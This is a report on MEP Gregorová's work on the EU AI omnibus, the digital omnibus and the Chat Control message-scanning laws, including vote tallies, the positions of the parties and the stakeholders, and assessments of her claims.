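The Commission proposed the AI omnibus in November 2025, about fifteen months after the AI Act came into force. The Act's rules for high-risk AI, such as systems used in hiring, education and policing, were due to apply from August 2026. The Commission wanted to postpone them until December 2027 at the latest, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices, mainly because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late.

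The proposed delay to the high-risk rules also affected facial recognition, because those rules require approval for searching recorded footage. The ban on live use had applied since February 2025. The Parliament accepted most of the delay in March 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus AI Act delay explained 2026* (2026). Sergey Lagodinsky, Gregorová's colleague in Greens/EFA, warned of a loophole. The Act largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply, so a later start allows more systems to qualify for the exemption.

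Michael McNamara of the liberal Renew group led the work for the civil liberties committee, and Arba Kokalari of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) led it for the internal market committee, according to Agence Europe's *EPP and Renew Europe take over task of simplifying AI Act* (2026). Gregorová became shadow rapporteur for the civil liberties committee on 26 January. European Parliament records show that she then discussed the file with the French AI company Mistral, a technology industry association, the Czech Confederation of Industry, the Ada Lovelace Institute (a British research organisation) and the Civil Liberties Union for Europe.

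Supporters of the omnibus argued that companies needed clearer, more workable rules. McNamara told Gript, an Irish news site, that he would focus on legal certainty, proportionality and enforceability to keep Europe competitive and trusted. The right-wing ECR group voted for the committee compromise but wanted it to go further, according to its statement *ECR backs AI Omnibus but warns Europe still needs a competitiveness push*. The missing standards were a good reason for some delay, since companies would otherwise have had to follow rules before they knew how inspectors would judge compliance, but a weaker reason for exempting whole industries.

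Greens/EFA saw the proposal as deregulation under the pretext of cutting red tape. But the group also used it to add a ban on "nudifiers", AI tools that make nude or sexual images of real people without their consent. The group's amendment put the ban in the Parliament's position, according to Greens/EFA's *AI nudifier ban will protect women and children in EU*.

The talks with the governments then stalled over exemptions from the AI Act. Gregorová said she had come to close a deal on banning nudifiers, and accused the EPP of siding with the far right to exempt companies instead. She said the industry's interest had "prevailed in EPP and part of Renew over anything else", according to Greens/EFA's *EPP stalls AI omnibus negotiations with far right*. This was one side's account of a closed negotiation, published while the bargaining continued.

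The negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026, and the Parliament adopted it on 16 June. The ban on nudifiers was due to take effect by the end of the year, and Greens/EFA presented the result as a win for women and children. Amnesty International and eight other organisations had asked MEPs and governments to reject the deal. They argued in Amnesty International's *AI Omnibus deal lawmakers should reject a rollback of AI safeguards* (2026) that it weakened the AI Act and encouraged industry to lobby for more changes. Gregorová criticised the EPP before the deal was reached, so her criticism isn't a judgment of the final law.

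### Data rules and AI liability

Gregorová is also a shadow rapporteur on the digital omnibus, which the Commission proposed at the same time as the AI omnibus. The digital omnibus would amend the GDPR and other digital laws, partly to make it easier for companies to train AI on personal data. Since January 2026 she has discussed it with the privacy organisation noyb, the European Data Protection Supervisor and companies including Mozilla, DuckDuckGo and Shopify. Her group, Greens/EFA, wants an authority to enforce the existing rules instead of a free pass for large technology companies (*Digitaler Omnibus Grünen/EFA fordern Umsetzungsbehörde statt Freibrief für Big Tech*).

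In September 2024, Gregorová became shadow rapporteur for a committee opinion on a 2022 AI liability proposal, which would have helped people harmed by AI claim compensation. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement.

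### How message scanning works

Chat Control is the critics' name for two EU laws, a temporary one that lets companies scan private messages for child sexual abuse material and a permanent one that is still under negotiation. Gregorová has been the Greens/EFA shadow rapporteur on the permanent law since September 2024. She took on the extension of the temporary rules in January 2026.

The scanning software can look for:

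- **Known images and videos:** It computes a digital fingerprint of each file and compares it with the fingerprints of confirmed abuse material.
- **New images and videos:** There is no fingerprint to match, so an AI model has to estimate whether the picture shows abuse.
- **Grooming:** It looks for patterns in text that suggest an adult is approaching a child for sexual abuse.

Searches for new material and grooming rely on estimates, so they are more prone to error than fingerprint matching. The legal scholar Stephan Dreyer warns in *EU Extends Voluntary Chat Control* (2026) that a false match can send someone's private pictures to a reporting agency, and he also sets out the legal objections.

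With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient can read a message, so the company can't scan it on its servers. The company would need client-side scanning, in which the phone or computer checks the content before encrypting it. The Commission's 2022 proposal for the permanent law included this, but the Parliament rejected it, and the governments did too after years of talks.

### The votes of 2026

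The EU's ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of messages, but a temporary exemption has let companies scan them voluntarily since 2021. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) names Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo as the companies that do. The exemption was due to end on 3 April 2026, and the Commission proposed to extend it for two years.

Gregorová wanted to end untargeted scanning. Her Amendment 5 limited scanning to individual users or groups "in respect of whom there are reasonable grounds of suspicion" (European Parliament, 2026). A suspected indirect link to abuse material was enough, but a judicial authority had to identify the users. Breyer wrote that the amendment passed narrowly.

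The Parliament then adopted its full position on 11 March by a large majority. The position included her amendment, shortened the extension to August 2027 and excluded encrypted messages. Companies could look for new material or grooming only after a specific report, such as one from a user, according to the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*.

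The Council did not accept these limits, and the Parliament rejected the Commission's original proposal on 26 March. The exemption lapsed a week later. The Council then sent its own version back for a second reading, where the rules favour the Council because its text stands unless an absolute majority of all MEPs (360 at the time) votes to reject or amend it.

| Date | Vote | For | Against | Abstentions | Result |
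|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 11 March | Extend the exemption with the Parliament's limits | 458 | 103 | 63 | Passed |
| 26 March | Adopt the Commission's extension | 228 | 311 | 92 | Failed |
| 7 July | Use an urgent procedure for the second reading | 331 | 304 | 11 | Passed |
| 9 July | Reject the Council's text | 314 | 276 | 17 | Failed: 360 needed |
| 9 July | Reject the text after amendment | 276 | 286 | 30 | Failed |

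Between the two votes on 9 July, MEPs reached the absolute majority needed to pass a Greens/EFA amendment that kept end-to-end encrypted messages out of the law. In Greens/EFA's *ChatControl return* (2026), Gregorová called the day a "bittersweet victory" because encryption was safe but mass scanning had passed. The group said most MEPs had voted against the proposal. That was true of the first vote, but the figures in European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse online* (2026) show that in the second, slightly more MEPs voted to keep the amended text than to reject it. Protecting encryption may have made the law acceptable to some of them.

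Gregorová also objected to the procedure, saying on the floor that the urgent vote broke the Parliament's own rules. She afterwards accused the EPP of abusing its position as the largest group. Dreyer considered the procedure unusual but formally within the EU treaties, and thought the hurry had prevented proper parliamentary scrutiny. His view of the treaties doesn't settle whether the vote broke the Parliament's internal rules.

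Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reported that the governments accepted the amended text in July. It is now Regulation (EU) 2026/1881 and applies until 3 April 2028, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a digest by the anoni.net community. The regulation allows companies to scan unencrypted messages without suspecting anyone, but doesn't require them to.

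### The case for scanning and her answer

Child protection organisations want companies to be able to scan widely because scanning finds abuse that nobody has reported. Kerry Smith, head of the Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove abuse images online, called the March rejection "a devastating failure" in Daily Sabah's *EU lawmakers reject extension of child abuse detection rules*. Smith said companies would have to switch off proven tools and more children would suffer. Four EU commissioners had also urged MEPs to extend the exemption. The foundation argues that fingerprint matching is effective and protects privacy. A coalition of children's rights groups wants a permanent legal basis that also covers grooming.

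Gregorová denies that the choice is between privacy and child protection. In Greens/EFA's *Rerun of vote on ChatControl 1.0*, she said the Parliament had backed better measures: monitoring suspects with a judge's permission, stronger moderation on platforms and improved investigations. She had also heard from campaigners on the other side, including a Czech youth leader from the Brave Movement, a group that fights child sexual abuse.

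She went further after the March vote, saying in Greens/EFA's *Rejected ChatControl 1.0 extension* that the system "simply did not work". That claim is hard to reconcile with Dreyer's assessment. He has serious legal doubts about mass scanning, but says it can identify many abuse images and seems effective for removing them and pursuing offenders. Targeted scanning also requires a suspect, so it will miss people whom nobody has reason to suspect.

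Gregorová's case is stronger on proportionality, meaning whether the results justify searching everyone's messages. Dreyer suggests alternatives similar to hers, including targeted orders and better-equipped investigators. He also says the lapse in April was a poor test of what happens without scanning, because most platforms kept scanning without a clear legal basis.

### The permanent law

The negotiators settled most of the permanent law in the first half of 2026 and provisionally agreed to leave out encrypted messages. The main dispute is over whom companies may scan. The Council wants to let them scan all users voluntarily, while the Parliament wants to oblige them to scan suspects (Meister, 2026, *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*). Gregorová has promised to defend the Parliament's position, so she does not oppose all scanning. Some privacy advocates consider even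 orders to scan only suspects a danger to private communication.

The governments are also divided. At least nine want to let companies search for known material, new material and grooming, while some others would allow only searches for known material, according to *歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026), the fuller Chinese version of the anoni.net digest. France and Hungary insist on including grooming. Spain's representative pointed out that a Spanish organisation had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok.

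A sixth round of talks ended in late September without agreement on private chats. In November, a leaked German diplomatic cable suggested that the Irish presidency of the Council was considering bypassing Gregorová and the other shadow rapporteurs by bringing in the leaders of the political groups. The presidency had reached compromises with the rapporteur, the Spanish EPP member Javier Zarzalejos, but the shadow rapporteurs would not support them. Gregorová said the strategy worried her, according to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026). The presidency denied having contacted the group leaders.

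She told Rudl that the Parliament would not give way because any text allowing mass surveillance was unlawful and would fail in court. Dreyer lends this some support. He notes that the EU's top court has accepted mass surveillance by states only under strict conditions, and he sees a problem in letting private companies do what states probably could not. A legal challenge is plausible, but Gregorová is more certain of the outcome than he is.

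Another leak, on 1 December, reopened the dispute over encryption. The Irish presidency had proposed removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages in the rules on voluntary scanning, and the German Bar Association warned that this could allow client-side scanning. Nearly 600 cybersecurity and privacy scientists signed an open letter against untargeted scanning, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026). The next talks are due on 8 December. If they fail, the temporary rules will still apply until April 2028.

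### Wider risks from advanced AI

In her statements on the AI omnibus and Chat Control, Gregorová discusses present uses of technology, such as making fake nude images and scanning private messages. She doesn't mention loss of human control over advanced AI in them, and her support for strict rules on present uses is not evidence of what she thinks about that risk.
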